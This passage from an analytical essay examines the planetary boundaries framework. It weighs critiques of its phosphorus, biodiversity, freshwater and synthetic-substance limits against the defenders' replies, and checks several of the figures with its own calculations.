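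The reported flow of phosphorus to the sea more than doubled between 2009 and 2015, and the boundary changed from intact to transgressed. This also looks like an effect of changing estimates. The 2015 figure of 22 million tonnes matches one that Bennett, Carpenter and Nina Caraco published in 2001, but they put the natural inflow at about 8 million tonnes, not 1.1 million. The ocean limit is ten times the natural inflow, so on their baseline it would be 80 million tonnes, and people were far inside it. In 2011, Carpenter and Bennett described the limit as more than three times the current rate. Steffen and colleagues appear to have compared a high estimate of today's flow with a limit based on a low estimate of the natural one. The freshwater limit does not have this problem, because records of mined phosphorus are fairly good and comparing them with the limit of 6.2 million tonnes does not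 require knowing the natural flow.

### Whether a limit invites pollution up to it

William Schlesinger, a biogeochemist and then president of the Cary Institute of Ecosystem Studies, objected in 2009 to managing pollution by thresholds. He feared that people would take a limit as permission to pollute up to it, while slow and widespread damage continued below it. Walsh quoted him in TIME as saying that changes in global chemistry should alarm us "whether or not we cross a catastrophic threshold any time soon".

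His warning applies only to some boundaries. A limit that people have already exceeded leaves no room for more pollution, and in 2009 people were fixing several times the permitted amount of nitrogen. The ocean limit for phosphorus was just above the estimated inflow, so it left room for more, even though coastal seas were already losing oxygen. The cropland limit was also above the area then in use, and Rockström and colleagues expected farmers to use up this "allowed" expansion over the following decades.

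The framework's developers did not take up Schlesinger's objection in their 2012 replies to critics. They came closest in a 2011 article by Steffen, Rockström and Costanza, which said that local and regional work against pollution remained very important and that global limits should add to it. Victor Galaz and three colleagues, answering a different critic in *Planetary boundaries are valuable for policy* (2012), denied that the boundaries were a call to negotiate "static limits" and described them as a bid for "adaptive governance at multiple scales". Both answers explain what the boundaries were intended to do, but neither gives a government whose rivers are cleaner than the limit a reason to keep them that way.

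Nobody seems to have documented a government using a planetary boundary as permission to pollute more, and no government is legally bound by one. The best evidence comes from legally binding limits. In the 1970s the United States set national air quality standards, and environmentalists worried about places where the air was cleaner than the standard. The Sierra Club sued, and in 1972 a court ruled that the law did not let clean air deteriorate to the permitted level. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson later found that 26 to 45 percent fewer new plants in polluting industries opened in counties that failed the standard for ground-level ozone, where rules were stricter, and that companies built in cleaner counties instead. So polluters do move to places where pollution is still below the limit. The study does not show that total pollution rose, and the standards also forced reductions in the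 dirtiest places.

Congress responded in 1977 by adding a second rule for areas with clean air, which allows only a small increase over the existing level even where pollution is far below the national standard. The planetary boundaries have no such rule, and Schulte-Uebbing's two totals for nitrogen surplus, 43 and 57 million tonnes, show how much difference one would make. The difference of 14 million tonnes is the surplus that clean regions could add if they used more nitrogen to raise harvests, and some of those regions have many people who do not get enough to eat.

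## Species extinction and the charge that the boundaries are arbitrary

Farm pollution also helps drive species to extinction, along with hunting, land clearing and introduced species. Rockström and colleagues set a separate boundary for species loss of at most 10 extinctions per million species per year, with a zone of uncertainty from 10 to 100. Ecologists have criticized this number since soon after it appeared, and some use it to argue that planetary boundaries in general are arbitrary.

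### Ten extinctions per million species

The boundary is ten extinctions per million species per year. For the roughly 11,000 species of birds, that is about one extinction every nine years. The fossil record suggests that between 0.1 and 1 species per million died out each year before people began to drive extinctions, so the boundary is 10 to 100 times the natural rate. Rockström and colleagues estimated that species were already disappearing at more than 100 per million a year, which is above the upper end of the zone of uncertainty.

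Rockström and colleagues reasoned that an extinction rate within about ten times the natural one would be relatively safe. They did not derive either edge of the zone from the effects of such rates on forests, seas or the climate. They had good reasons to think that losing species makes ecosystems more fragile. If five kinds of insect pollinate a plant, it can survive a year when one kind fails, and each extinction uses up some of that reserve. But the size of the reserve depends on which species have gone and how many are left, and a yearly rate measures neither. They called the extinction rate an interim indicator, "weaker" than a direct measure of how living things keep the Earth stable, which scientists did not yet have.

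### Looking for a better measure

Mace, Reyers and colleagues (2014), in *Approaches to defining a planetary boundary for biodiversity*, concluded that extinction rates and species counts are weak measures and "do not scale well" from one place to the whole planet. They proposed three other bases for a limit: the genetic variety of living things, the range of functions that species perform, and the condition and extent of the world's biomes, such as tropical forest and tundra. Their co-authors included Steffen and Cornell, who worked on the 2015 revision of the framework, so people responsible for the boundary accepted much of this criticism.

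The 2015 revision split the boundary in two. For genetic diversity, Steffen and colleagues wanted to measure how much evolutionary history the surviving species represent, but nobody had the data for the whole planet. In the meantime, they kept the extinction limit of 10 and added a goal of 1. For the functions that species perform, they adopted the biodiversity intactness index, which compares the average abundance of many species with their abundance in undisturbed habitat. If a farmed valley has 50 percent of the undisturbed number of one bird, 90 percent of a second and 100 percent of a third, its index is 80 percent.

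They put the intactness boundary at 90 percent, with a zone of uncertainty down to 30 percent because they had little evidence of how the Earth responds when the index falls. Their estimate of the current value, 84 percent, covered only southern Africa. The following year Tim Newbold, an ecologist at University College London, and colleagues estimated that land use had pushed the index below 90 percent on 58 percent of the world's land. The Scientist reported that Owen Lewis, an Oxford ecologist who did not work on that study, argued for taking precautions now because it was too risky to wait and see the long-term consequences.

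But most of the ecosystems below the 90 percent limit still function. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* (2020) suggests that either the damage arrives late or the limit is too strict. It also describes the range from 30 to 90 percent as too wide to be much use for policy.

In 2023 Richardson and colleagues dropped the index because scientists still didn't understand well how it relates to the workings of the Earth. They replaced it with the share of plant growth that people harvest or prevent, for example by turning forest into less productive fields. Plants added about 56 billion tonnes of carbon a year in the Holocene, and people now take the equivalent of 30 percent of that. The boundary is 10 percent, so people would have to take two thirds less to get back inside it.

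| | 2009 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinctions per million species a year: limit (far edge) | 10 (100) | 10 (100) | 10 (100) |
| Extinctions: actual | over 100 | 100 to 1,000 | over 100 |
| Function of living things: measure | none | intactness index | plant growth taken by people |
| Function: limit (far edge) | none | 90% (30%) | 10% (20%) |
| Function: actual | none | 84%, southern Africa only | 30% |

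The new measure has a clear physical meaning, because all other life on land depends on the plant growth that people leave. Researchers can estimate it from harvest statistics and vegetation models. But it measures pressure on living things and shows little about which of them survive. A timber plantation that grows as fast as the forest it replaced hardly affects the figure until someone cuts it down, even if most of the forest's species have gone. The extinction rate, which Rockström's group adopted as a stopgap in 2009, is still the measure for the other half of the boundary.

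The 2020 modelling study also contains one of the few attempts to find a threshold for how much plant growth can be removed. The researchers simulated the plants and animals of four biomes and removed increasing amounts of vegetation. Changes often became abrupt and irreversible once they had removed over 80 percent, especially among animals high in the food chain. That level applies to single places, and a world average of 30 percent includes many fields where people take more than 80 percent. The model therefore supports the idea that taking too much plant growth can cause abrupt, irreversible change in an ecosystem, but it can't justify 10 percent as the limit for the planet.

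### The Breakthrough Institute's case against the numbers

When *Nature* published the short version of the framework in 2009, its editors welcomed the attempt but called most of the exact values, and some of the measures, arbitrary. They pointed out that scientists had no consensus on capping extinctions at ten times the natural rate.

Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist (2012) developed the charge at length in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*. They worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours technology and economic growth as answers to environmental problems. They found no global threshold for land use, biodiversity, nitrogen, fresh water, aerosols or chemical pollution, and concluded that any limit on these six processes is arbitrary: "A lax boundary may result in more degradation. A strict boundary less."

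Rockström and colleagues had already said much the same about thresholds, so both sides agreed on most of the facts in the review and disagreed about what followed from them.

Nordhaus and colleagues argued that where there is no threshold, people should weigh the harms and benefits of each change, which differ from place to place. Using less fertiliser in Africa, for example, would not clean up rivers elsewhere. They quoted the development researcher Steve Bass, who asked why farmers should stop at 15 percent of the world's land instead of 10 or 20. They also saw no reason to leave grazing or fire off the list of processes if a process belongs there because it adds to the Earth's resilience.

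Their argument against the Holocene baseline is harder to answer. A stable climate clearly helped farming, but they saw little evidence that Holocene levels of nitrogen or forest were especially good for people. Billions of people now eat because farming has departed from those levels, and human welfare has risen for decades while most of the benefits people get from ecosystems have declined. Their evidence covers only the past, and a slow harm such as the melting of an ice sheet would not yet appear in welfare statistics. Still, the 2009 paper gave little evidence linking most of its boundaries to human well-being, and the burden of showing a link lies with those who propose the limits.

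For extinctions, they worked out how long the limit would take to produce a mass extinction, which palaeontologists commonly define as the loss of three quarters of all species in a short geological period. At 10 per million a year it would take 138,000 years. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Extinctions per million species a year | Species lost in a century | Years until three quarters are gone |
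|---|---|---|
| 1 (top of the natural range) | 0.01% | 1.4 million |
| 10 (boundary) | 0.1% | 139,000 |
| 100 (far edge) | 1% | 13,900 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1,390 |

They called the boundary extremely precautionary on this evidence. But a mass extinction is a poor standard for safety, since people could lose fisheries and pollinators long before three quarters of species had gone. Their review's stronger point is that a rate means little without a period of time. A world that lost 100 species per million a year for 50 years would lose 0.5 percent of its species. A world that kept exactly to the limit of 10 for 1,000 years would lose 1 percent. Only the first would count as a serious transgression under the framework, although the second would lose more species. Allen objected to the carbon dioxide limit on similar grounds, because total emissions determine how far the climate warms.

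They also doubted that species are disappearing as fast as the framework claims. Only six birds and three mammals are known to have died out on the continents since 1500, which gives rates from about 0.6 to 7.4 times the natural one. This leaves out islands, where most recorded extinctions happened, and species that vanished before anyone described them. In 2014 the ecologist Stuart Pimm and colleagues examined the 1,230 bird species described since 1900. Thirteen had probably died out, or about 130 extinctions per million species a year. Pimm is one of the boundary's harshest critics, so he had no reason to inflate a number that supports it. If his estimate holds for other groups, humanity is past the limit whether the framework sets it at 10, 30 or 100.

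Global extinctions can also rise while the number of species in a given place increases. Settlers have doubled the number of plant species on many oceanic islands by introducing new ones. Montserrat Vilà and colleagues analysed more than 1,000 field studies of invaded sites and found that native species usually declined while plant growth and several other processes increased. Governments could therefore stay within the extinction limit while local ecosystems got worse, or exceed it while many kept functioning. Nordhaus and colleagues used this mismatch to reject any single global limit, and it also supports Mace's narrower conclusion that the extinction rate is the wrong thing to limit.

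### Whether life on land can tip all at once

In *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* in 2013, Barry Brook and colleagues, including Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, considered whether life on land has a global threshold. They accepted that people can tip local and regional ecosystems. But they reasoned that all life on land would tip together only if ecosystems everywhere faced similar pressure and responded in a similar way, or if a collapse on one continent spread to the others. Neither is likely, because farmers clear forest in some countries and replant it in others, dry grassland and rainforest respond differently, and oceans separate the continents. Brook and colleagues expected these local shifts to add up to fairly smooth global change.

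Terry Hughes, a coral reef scientist, and colleagues replied in the same journal that the framework had never assumed a planetary tipping point for the biosphere. They listed ecosystems with more than one stable state, such as reefs that turn from coral to seaweed. They also pointed to research suggesting that a planetary tipping point might exist, including a 2012 paper by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues. Barnosky's group noted that people had converted about 43 percent of the land, and that in small landscapes, altering half or more of the patches can tip the rest.

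Brook's argument is stronger, because a landscape whose patches exchange seeds, water and animals is a poor guide to continents that exchange hardly any. Continents do share an atmosphere, so if the Amazon dried out and released its carbon, the extra warming would reach Siberia. But that damage would spread through warming, which the carbon dioxide boundary already covers. Nobody has described a comparable way for species loss itself to spread around the world.

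### An undefined limit that may do harm

In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018), Montoya, Donohue and Pimm went further and called the science implausible and the resulting policies pernicious. They argued that the critical extinction rate has no working definition. The rate spikes whenever the last member of a species dies, so somebody must choose a period over which to average it. They also saw no mechanism by which a high rate would cause a planetary collapse. Polynesian settlers in Hawaii wiped out so many species that the global rate for that decade would have been exceptional, yet the effects stayed on the islands.

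A rough calculation supports the critics. By one estimate, the people who settled the remote Pacific islands drove about 1,000 bird species to extinction over some 3,000 years, before Europeans arrived. Spread across 11,000 species, that is about 30 extinctions per million species a year, well inside the zone of uncertainty of 10 to 100. Birds were past the boundary for three millennia of the Holocene, the baseline period, and no one has linked this to any change in the planet as a whole, though it mattered a great deal on the islands. This doesn't show that a high rate across all groups and continents would be harmless, but a limit on the rate counts the loss of a flightless island rail the same as the loss of a pollinator that half a continent depends on for food.

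The lack of a definition is a fault, but the framework's developers could easily fix it by specifying an average over, say, a century. The missing mechanism is a more serious fault.

The evidence of harm is weaker. Montoya and colleagues' main example was European forestry, where advisers had recommended thinning forests and planting hardier trees to keep timber production from reaching a tipping point. These measures threatened old forests and the species that live in them. But the advice came from the broader idea of resilience and did not draw on the extinction limit. Montoya and colleagues also reported that conservation bodies were beginning to abandon the framework, but did not name any.

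They worried, as Schlesinger had, that defining a safe space would encourage people to use it up, and that managers would stop trusting scientists who announced a catastrophe nobody could see. The first worry hardly applies to extinctions yet, because the extinction rate is at least ten times the limit. Even if the rate fell back to the limit, about 80 of the world's 8 million species could still go extinct each year.

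In their reply, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen asked why people would relax after meeting the boundary but not after meeting the targets that Montoya's group praised, such as protecting 17 percent of the land. The question is fair, but the two kinds of target differ in practice, because a ministry can create a protected area and send wardens to it but can't control the world's extinction rate. Another of the praised targets, preventing the extinction of known threatened species, allows no losses among them.

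### A boundary without a threshold

The three scientists published that reply in November 2017, in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework*. They mainly argued that a boundary does not presuppose a threshold, and that whether ecosystems have thresholds was "immaterial" to the framework. They said they had "never claimed" a planetary tipping point for biodiversity, and the 2015 revision stated that a boundary is not equivalent to a threshold. They included biodiversity because living things help to regulate the climate, the water cycle and the flows of nutrients.

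Montoya and colleagues were wrong to write that the framework treats 10 extinctions per million species-years as a tipping point. The 2009 paper's definition of a boundary did not require a threshold, and the paper classed biodiversity among the slow variables.

But many careful readers had made the same mistake, and the framework's supporters had contributed to it. *A planetary boundary for biodiversity* (2015), published by Future Earth, an international research network on sustainability, likened boundaries to avalanche signs and dashboard lights that warn people they are nearing a potential threshold. A 2017 study of a dying English woodland, *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback*, introduces planetary boundaries as a concept that "depends on the existence of ecological thresholds".

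Montoya's group also criticised Rockström's talks, in which they said he described the 1989 collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery as a very precise tipping point, and that year as the boundary between the Holocene and a new epoch shaped by people. Cod catches had in fact been around 300,000 tonnes a year for decades, more than tripled in the 1960s, and then fell steeply, as catches in other fisheries had done long before. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen dismissed a 2017 talk at the World Economic Forum as unrelated to the framework, but did not address "Abundance with Planetary Boundaries", the talk that Montoya's group cited for the cod example.

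The exchange in the journal ended with *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, also from 2018, in which the critics, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, argued that the reply had left the term meaningless. The framework's developers had compared a tipping point to a cliff and the boundary to a fence near it. The critics asked what the fence was for if there might be no cliff. They complained that the label on the framework's diagram had changed from extinction rate to genetic diversity, which nobody can measure for the whole planet. They also claimed that land use, the main cause of extinctions, was nowhere near its boundary in any version of the framework. This was wrong, because the 2015 revision had put land use past its boundary.

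Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied in *A doubly frustrating exchange* (March 2018) that the 2015 revision defines the control variable, boundary and zone for each process. But the revision gives none of these for novel entities, and for biodiversity it uses an extinction rate that its users call provisional and an index with a current value for only one part of Africa.

A limit can make sense without a threshold. Drivers become steadily more likely to die as they go faster, and governments still set speed limits. They can defend a limit of 50 kilometres an hour in a town by showing how many pedestrians survive a collision at that speed and at higher ones. A planetary boundary without a threshold is likewise a standard that people have chosen. The critics are right that it then loses the authority of a natural fact, and that whoever sets it has to say how much harm it allows. The 2009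 paper called its boundaries "non-negotiable", which suits a threshold much better than a chosen standard. For extinctions, the framework still has no equivalent of the pedestrian survival figures.

### What pooled field data can reveal

These arguments leave open how often ecosystems have thresholds. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change*, using the largest dataset then assembled for the purpose. Montoya was also a co-author, so the study came partly from the framework's critics. The researchers collected 36 sets of results from meta-analyses, which combine many earlier studies. These contained 4,601 measurements from field experiments and observations. Each compared an ecosystem under some pressure, such as warming, fertiliser, fishing or lost species, with a similar one under less pressure or none, and recorded how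 far a process such as plant growth had changed.

If thresholds are common, the results should change character as the pressure rises. Below any threshold, ecosystems should respond modestly. Once the pressure is strong enough to tip some of them, the responses should spread out, because tipped and untipped ecosystems now differ widely, and they may separate into two clusters. Hillebrand and colleagues tested for both patterns:

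| Test | Sets of data, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Response changes as pressure rises | 23 |
| Spread of responses changes significantly | 8 |
| Spread changes in the way a threshold would cause | 3 |
| Responses fall into separate clusters | 0 |

The three sets that fitted a threshold concerned mammals and land use, corals and warming, and soil microbes and fertiliser. When the researchers pooled everything, the spread of responses widened only in the top 3.5 percent of the range of pressure, where people had severely damaged the ecosystem. Some responses were more than fivefold even at the weakest pressures. The researchers concluded that "safe operating spaces" probably can't be calculated from data.

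They also ran their tests on artificial data with planted thresholds. The tests found the thresholds when the data had little random variation, but usually missed them when it had a moderate amount, unless every ecosystem tipped at the same point. The lakes from earlier show why. Suppose a hundred lakes turn turbid at different phosphorus inflows, spread evenly between 10 and 20 tonnes a year. Every lake has a sharp threshold, but the share of turbid lakes rises in a straight line as inflow increases over that range. The study is therefore good evidence that nobody can read thresholds off pooled data, but weaker evidence that ecosystems lack them.

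The experiments were also short, rarely lasting more than a few tens of generations of the organisms involved. *Special feature*, a 2021 synthesis of long ecological records, many from sediments, reports several past cases of ecosystems reorganising under outside pressure. The English woodland study also found thresholds in the number of fungi, lichens and ground plants as more of the trees died. Hillebrand's group answers that such cases may be a biased sample, because ecologists who look for a threshold and find none have little to publish. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* (2022) attributes the split partly to the different scales at which the two camps work and partly to their methods, since some look for patterns across many places and others for mechanisms in one.

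Defenders of the framework replied that pooled results could help to set limits by showing the pressure at which responses typically become unacceptable, much as de Vries did for nitrogen in rivers. Hillebrand's group doubted that politicians would respect the result. Fishing quotas regularly exceed the catches that scientists recommend, and when scientists give a range, officials tend to choose from its upper part. This is stronger evidence for Schlesinger's fear than anything known about planetary boundaries. It also suggests that publishing both edges of a zone is risky if the people who set the final limit gain from a higher one.

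### African wildlife

Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026) renewed criticism of the biodiversity boundary in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, published in *Science Advances* on 25 February 2026. They also criticised the Living Planet Index, which the conservation group WWF uses to report an average fall of 73 percent in monitored wildlife populations over 50 years. They reasoned that if the planet had passed a tipping point, it should show in sub-Saharan Africa, where the human population has grown three and a half times in that period.

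They examined 1,623 series of animal counts from the index. In 65 percent of them, researchers had counted the animals only two to four times, and the numbers sometimes jumped tenfold between neighbouring years, probably because of bad counts. Populations counted at least seven times grew or stayed about level on average. A fall of 73 percent would require a loss of nearly 3 percent every year. Of the 14 species with the best data, all mammals, only the black rhino had mostly declining populations, because of poaching. Elephants in southern Africa, about three quarters of the total, have slowly increased over the past 25 years.

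This is strong evidence against the index's reported fall of 76 percent for Africa, and against the claim that the continent's wildlife has already collapsed. It is much weaker evidence against the boundary, since neither of the boundary's measures counts elephants. The best-counted animals also tend to live where people look after them, and Pimm and colleagues credit good management and note that many of these species now occupy a fraction of their former range. The framework assumes no global threshold for biodiversity, so it does not predict a sudden collapse when people cross the boundary. The study would refute a tipping point, but Rockström's group says it never proposed one.

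Their other complaint is harder to dismiss. The framework has used three sets of measures for biodiversity in 14 years, and humanity has been past the boundary under all three. The damage may be so large that any reasonable measure would detect it. But nobody outside the framework can check this, because none of the limits in the three sets comes with a stated level of harm.

### Three different claims

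Critics and defenders have often argued past each other because the word "arbitrary" can stand for three claims, which need different evidence.

Species loss probably has no global threshold. Brook's argument supports this view, nobody has found a mechanism that contradicts it, and the framework's developers do not rely on a threshold there. The climate does have thresholds, because ice sheets can tip, and so do many lakes and reefs. For the other processes, whether a threshold exists depends on scale. Clearing land may tip the Amazon, for example, even if the world's land as a whole has no threshold.

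For most of the ecosystems in Hillebrand's data, the evidence fits a threshold at an unknown position at least as well as it fits no threshold. An unknown threshold also fits the ice sheets, whose estimated tipping points span two degrees or more. Rockström and colleagues designed their lower-end rule for such cases, and critics undermine it here only if they can show that experts don't know even roughly where the danger begins. Hillebrand's finding of large responses to weak pressures comes closest to showing this. If the finding is right, no level is entirely safe, which is a reason to choose an acceptable risk openly but not to drop the limit.

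The claim that any number would do does not follow from either of the other two claims, and the evidence is against it. Losing 10 percent of species in a century is much worse than losing 0.1 percent, whether or not there is a threshold. Evidence can also rule out limits that are far too high or too low, as it did with the first guess for nitrogen, which was too low to feed the world. Critics have shown only that, within a wide range, nothing in the science favours an extinction limit of 10 over 5 or 30, and that the framework's developers chose a power of ten without saying what harm it would prevent.

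They could repair this by deriving the limit from an acceptable amount of harm. If governments agreed to lose no more than 0.1 percent of the world's species between now and 2100, the limit would be about 13 extinctions per million species a year, close to the existing one. Somebody would still have to choose the 0.1 percent, but a fisheries minister or a farmer could understand it and argue for a different figure.

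## Fresh water and synthetic substances

The planetary boundaries framework kept its stopgap limit on extinctions through three editions, but its 2023 revision changed both the method and the number for fresh water. It replaced a limit based on the point at which water runs short with one based on how much river flow and soil moisture varied before industrialization. The same revision set the framework's first limit for synthetic substances, at zero. Neither new limit came from estimating a range in which a threshold might lie and choosing its safe end.

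### The point at which water runs short

Hydrologists distinguish blue water, the water in rivers, lakes and aquifers, from green water, the rain that soaks into soil and returns to the air through plants and evaporation. They also distinguish withdrawing water from consuming it. A power station that takes in river water for cooling and returns most of it withdraws a lot but consumes little, whereas an irrigated field consumes much of what it receives. The 2009 limit applied to the consumption of blue water and was set at 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, with a zone of uncertainty up to 6,000.

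Rockström derived the zone from estimates of physical scarcity. About 42,500 cubic kilometres of water run off the land each year, but much of it flows in remote places or in floods, so people can use only 12,500 to 15,000. Earlier assessments had found that regions suffer severe scarcity once they withdraw more than 40 percent of the water available to them. Forty percent of the lower global estimate of usable water is 5,000 cubic kilometres. Another assessment put the onset of scarcity at about 6,000.

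These figures are for withdrawals, but the limit is for consumption. At the time people withdrew about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year and consumed about 2,600, or 65 percent. At that ratio, scarcity begins at a consumption of about 3,250 on the lower estimate, and consuming 4,000 would mean withdrawing about 6,150, which exceeds both estimates. The upper estimate also contains an error. The supplement describes it as 60 percent of 15,000, which is 9,000, but 6,000 is 40 percent. Whichever figure is right, the lower-end rule would have put the boundary nearer 3,250 than 4,000.

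Scarcity also measures trouble for farms and cities, whereas the framework is supposed to protect the Earth system. Rockström and colleagues had other harms in mind, such as the collapse of river habitats and changes in rainfall when land dries out. They used blue water consumption as a proxy for all of these, but gave no calculation connecting 4,000 cubic kilometres to any of them.

### How much water rivers can spare

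In *Towards a revised planetary boundary for consumptive freshwater use*, Gerten, Hoff, Rockström and colleagues (2013) started from the rivers instead. For each river basin they estimated how much water must stay in the channel to sustain fish and other river life, treated the remainder as available to people, and then added up the basins. Heistermann (2017), in *A planetary boundary on freshwater use is misleading*, reports their total as between 1,100 and 4,500 cubic kilometres a year. Gerten's group proposed the middle of that range, 2,800, as a provisional boundary. They put consumption at more than 1,700 and warned that people were approaching the limit rapidly.

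By the framework's own rule, the boundary should have been 1,100, the lower end of the range, which people had already passed. The group chose the middle instead, which put humanity within the boundary. Steffen and colleagues used neither number in the 2015 revision. They kept the global limit of 4,000 and added limits for single basins, which allow people to withdraw up to 25 percent of a river's average flow in dry months and 55 percent in wet ones. Heistermann complained that they never explained why they left the basin limits out of the global figure.

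Hydrologists also disagreed about how much water people consume. Jaramillo and Destouni (2015), in *Comment on "Planetary boundaries"*, objected that Steffen's group had ignored recent research and argued that consumption had already passed 4,000. Gerten, Rockström and colleagues (2015), in *Response to Comment on "Planetary boundaries"*, replied that this claim depended on high estimates, a different definition of consumption and extrapolation from a single case. They agreed that the field needed clearer definitions and better models.

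The definition matters because water that evaporates from reservoirs can be counted as human consumption or left out. Later in 2015, Jaramillo and Destouni analysed 100 large river basins and estimated that dams and irrigation had raised evaporation by about 3,560 cubic kilometres a year between the first and second halves of the period from 1901 to 2008, with an error of about 980. The 2009 supplement gives consumption as 415 cubic kilometres in 1900 and 887 in 1950. Adding either figure to the increase gives a total between about 4,000 and 4,450, which is at or past the limit, although the error is large enough to bring it back inside. Richardson and colleagues later used an estimate of about 1,700. These figures for human water consumption differ by a factor of more than two, whereas scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air to within a fraction of one part per million.

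### Whether a world total means anything

Heistermann, a hydrologist at the University of Potsdam, objected to having a global limit at all, rather than to either number. When people drain a river, the damage usually stays in its basin. Even when irrigation in Central Asia largely dried out the Aral Sea, the effects reached only somewhat beyond the basin. To become planetary, the harm would have to spread through the climate, for example because less evaporation in one region means less rain in another.

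He found no evidence that water consumption does this on a scale that could push a continent past a tipping point. Some studies suggest that irrigation increases rain downwind, while others suggest it cools the ground and reduces rain nearby. The 2009 paper's examples of abrupt drying, in the Sahel and the Amazon, came from studies that did not consider water consumption as a cause. He called putting a number on the boundary "arbitrary, premature, and misleading".

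He also feared that a global total would encourage people to offset damage in one place with savings in another. In 2015 Coca-Cola announced that it was close to "water neutral" because it had paid for conservation projects around the world to make up for the water in its drinks. Offsetting works for carbon dioxide because a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted, but water saved in Norway does nothing for a drying river in India. This is a stronger objection to the 2009 limit than the dispute over its size.

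### Limits drawn from past variation

In 2022 Lan Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues proposed a separate boundary for green water, based on soil moisture around plant roots, and concluded that people had already crossed it. Co-author Sofie te Wierik said in Nature Today's *Planetary boundaries update* that governments should pay attention to climate change, deforestation and soil degradation, which change green water. Richardson and colleagues adopted the idea in 2023 and applied it to river flow as well.

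Researchers divide the land into squares half a degree wide, or about 55 kilometres at the equator. For each square and calendar month, such as July, a model estimates the river flow in every year from 1661 to 1860, which gives 200 values. The normal range is what remains after removing the 10 driest and 10 wettest values. Any later July with a flow outside that range counts as a deviation.

They do the same for every square and month, then calculate what share of the world's ice-free land shows a deviation in a given year. The normal range excludes a tenth of the baseline months by construction, so this share was close to 10 percent even before industrialization, with a median of 9.4 percent for river flow and 9.8 percent for soil moisture. The boundary is the level that the share exceeded in only 10 of the 200 baseline years (5 percent), which is 10.2 percent for river flow and 11.1 percent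 for soil moisture.

In the 2023 revision, the current values are 18.2 and 15.8 percent. For river flow, the excess of 8 percentage points covers about 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Europe. On this measure, people crossed the limits in 1905 and 1929. On the old measure, they would still have been far inside the limit in 2023, at 1,700 cubic kilometres against a limit of 4,000.

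Richardson and colleagues explicitly assume that 1661–1860 represents the longer Holocene, and that notable departures from it endanger the functions of fresh water in the Earth system. The period covers less than 2 percent of the Holocene, and its climate was unusually cool. Earlier in the Holocene, the Sahara had vegetation and many lakes, and their disappearance by about 5,000 years ago displaced people across parts of Africa and Asia. Including this change in the baseline would loosen the limit, and it would also show that staying within the range of past conditions did not keep everyone safe.

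The evidence for the other assumption is thin too. A slightly unusual month counts as much as a disastrous one, and wetter soil counts as much as drought, even where farmers would welcome the rain. The limit is tight because the world total varied little in the past, so the boundary for river flow is 0.8 percentage points from a typical year. That past steadiness shows the system was disturbed little, but it is weak evidence of how much disturbance the system could take.

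The framework's developers do not use this rule elsewhere. If they did, the boundary for carbon dioxide would be about 285 parts per million, near the top of the pre-industrial range, and people would have crossed it around 1850. They chose 350 based on evidence about ice sheets. They had no comparable evidence for water, so they allowed almost no disturbance and called the settings "preliminary and highly precautionary". The far edge of the zone, 50 percent of the land, is provisional, and they do not derive it.

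The method still has an advantage over the 2009 limit because it doesn't require anyone to know where a threshold lies or guess how harm grows, and people lived under the baseline conditions for generations. It is a reasonable default where there is a long record and little other evidence. AI is too new to have such a record, so the method offers nothing to its regulators.

### The same method with newer models

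Nobody measured global river flow in 1661, so both the limit and the current value come from computer models. Virkki, Andersen and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation in *Regionally divergent drivers behind transgressions of the freshwater change planetary boundary*, using newer models and data up to 2019 instead of 2005. Their baseline was a simulated world with the long-term climate trend removed and land and water use fixed at 1901 levels.

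| | River flow, 2023 revision | River flow, Virkki | Soil moisture, 2023 revision | Soil moisture, Virkki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, share of land | 10.2% | 12.9% | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Latest value | 18.2% | 22.6% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Excess over the limit | 78% | 75% | 42% | 77% |
| Year of crossing | 1905 | 1940s | 1929 | 1940s |

The limit changed with the models, by 2.7 percentage points for river flow, which is more than three times the margin between a typical year and the boundary in the 2023 revision. The date of crossing also shifted by several decades. The models still showed that the limit was crossed long ago and that the trend is upward. The affected share of land grew by about 0.2 percentage points a year between 1990 and 2019, and at that pace it would take more than a century to reach 50 percent.

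Virkki and colleagues also found that climate change is now the main cause of the deviations. It accounts for nearly all the wet ones, while dams, irrigation and land clearing mostly add dry ones. They give some regional evidence of harm, connecting the drying they find in the Congo basin with an observed decline in forest productivity there, and the wetting of the far north with thawing permafrost.

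The new boundary also has a separate reference level for each of 1,280 regions, so it shows where the trouble is, which partly answers Heistermann. In the world total, however, a region that returns to normal can still cancel out another that dries up. The old limit was more practical in one way, because an agriculture minister could compare 4,000 cubic kilometres with what irrigation uses, which *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* puts at about 1,200 in process-based models and 1,800 in other assessments. The same paper describes working out food production's share of the new boundary as challenging. If the climate keeps warming, a country could stop irrigating entirely and still see its deviations increase.

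### Why synthetic substances had no number

The Holocene range of a synthetic substance such as DDT is zero, because none existed before people made it. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues looked for a harmful level instead of using this range, and could not find one.

There were then 80,000 to 100,000 chemicals on the world market. Researchers had some toxicity data for a few thousand of them and almost none on their combined effects. They knew thresholds for a few, such as the concentration of DDT in the eggs of birds of prey at which the shells become too thin. Rockström and colleagues considered finding a limit for each pollutant that lasts long and spreads worldwide, or starting from damage to living things, such as failed reproduction or disturbed brain development, whatever mixture caused it. They judged that neither could be done for all chemicals at the time, and that it was unclear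 how to combine the results into one number.

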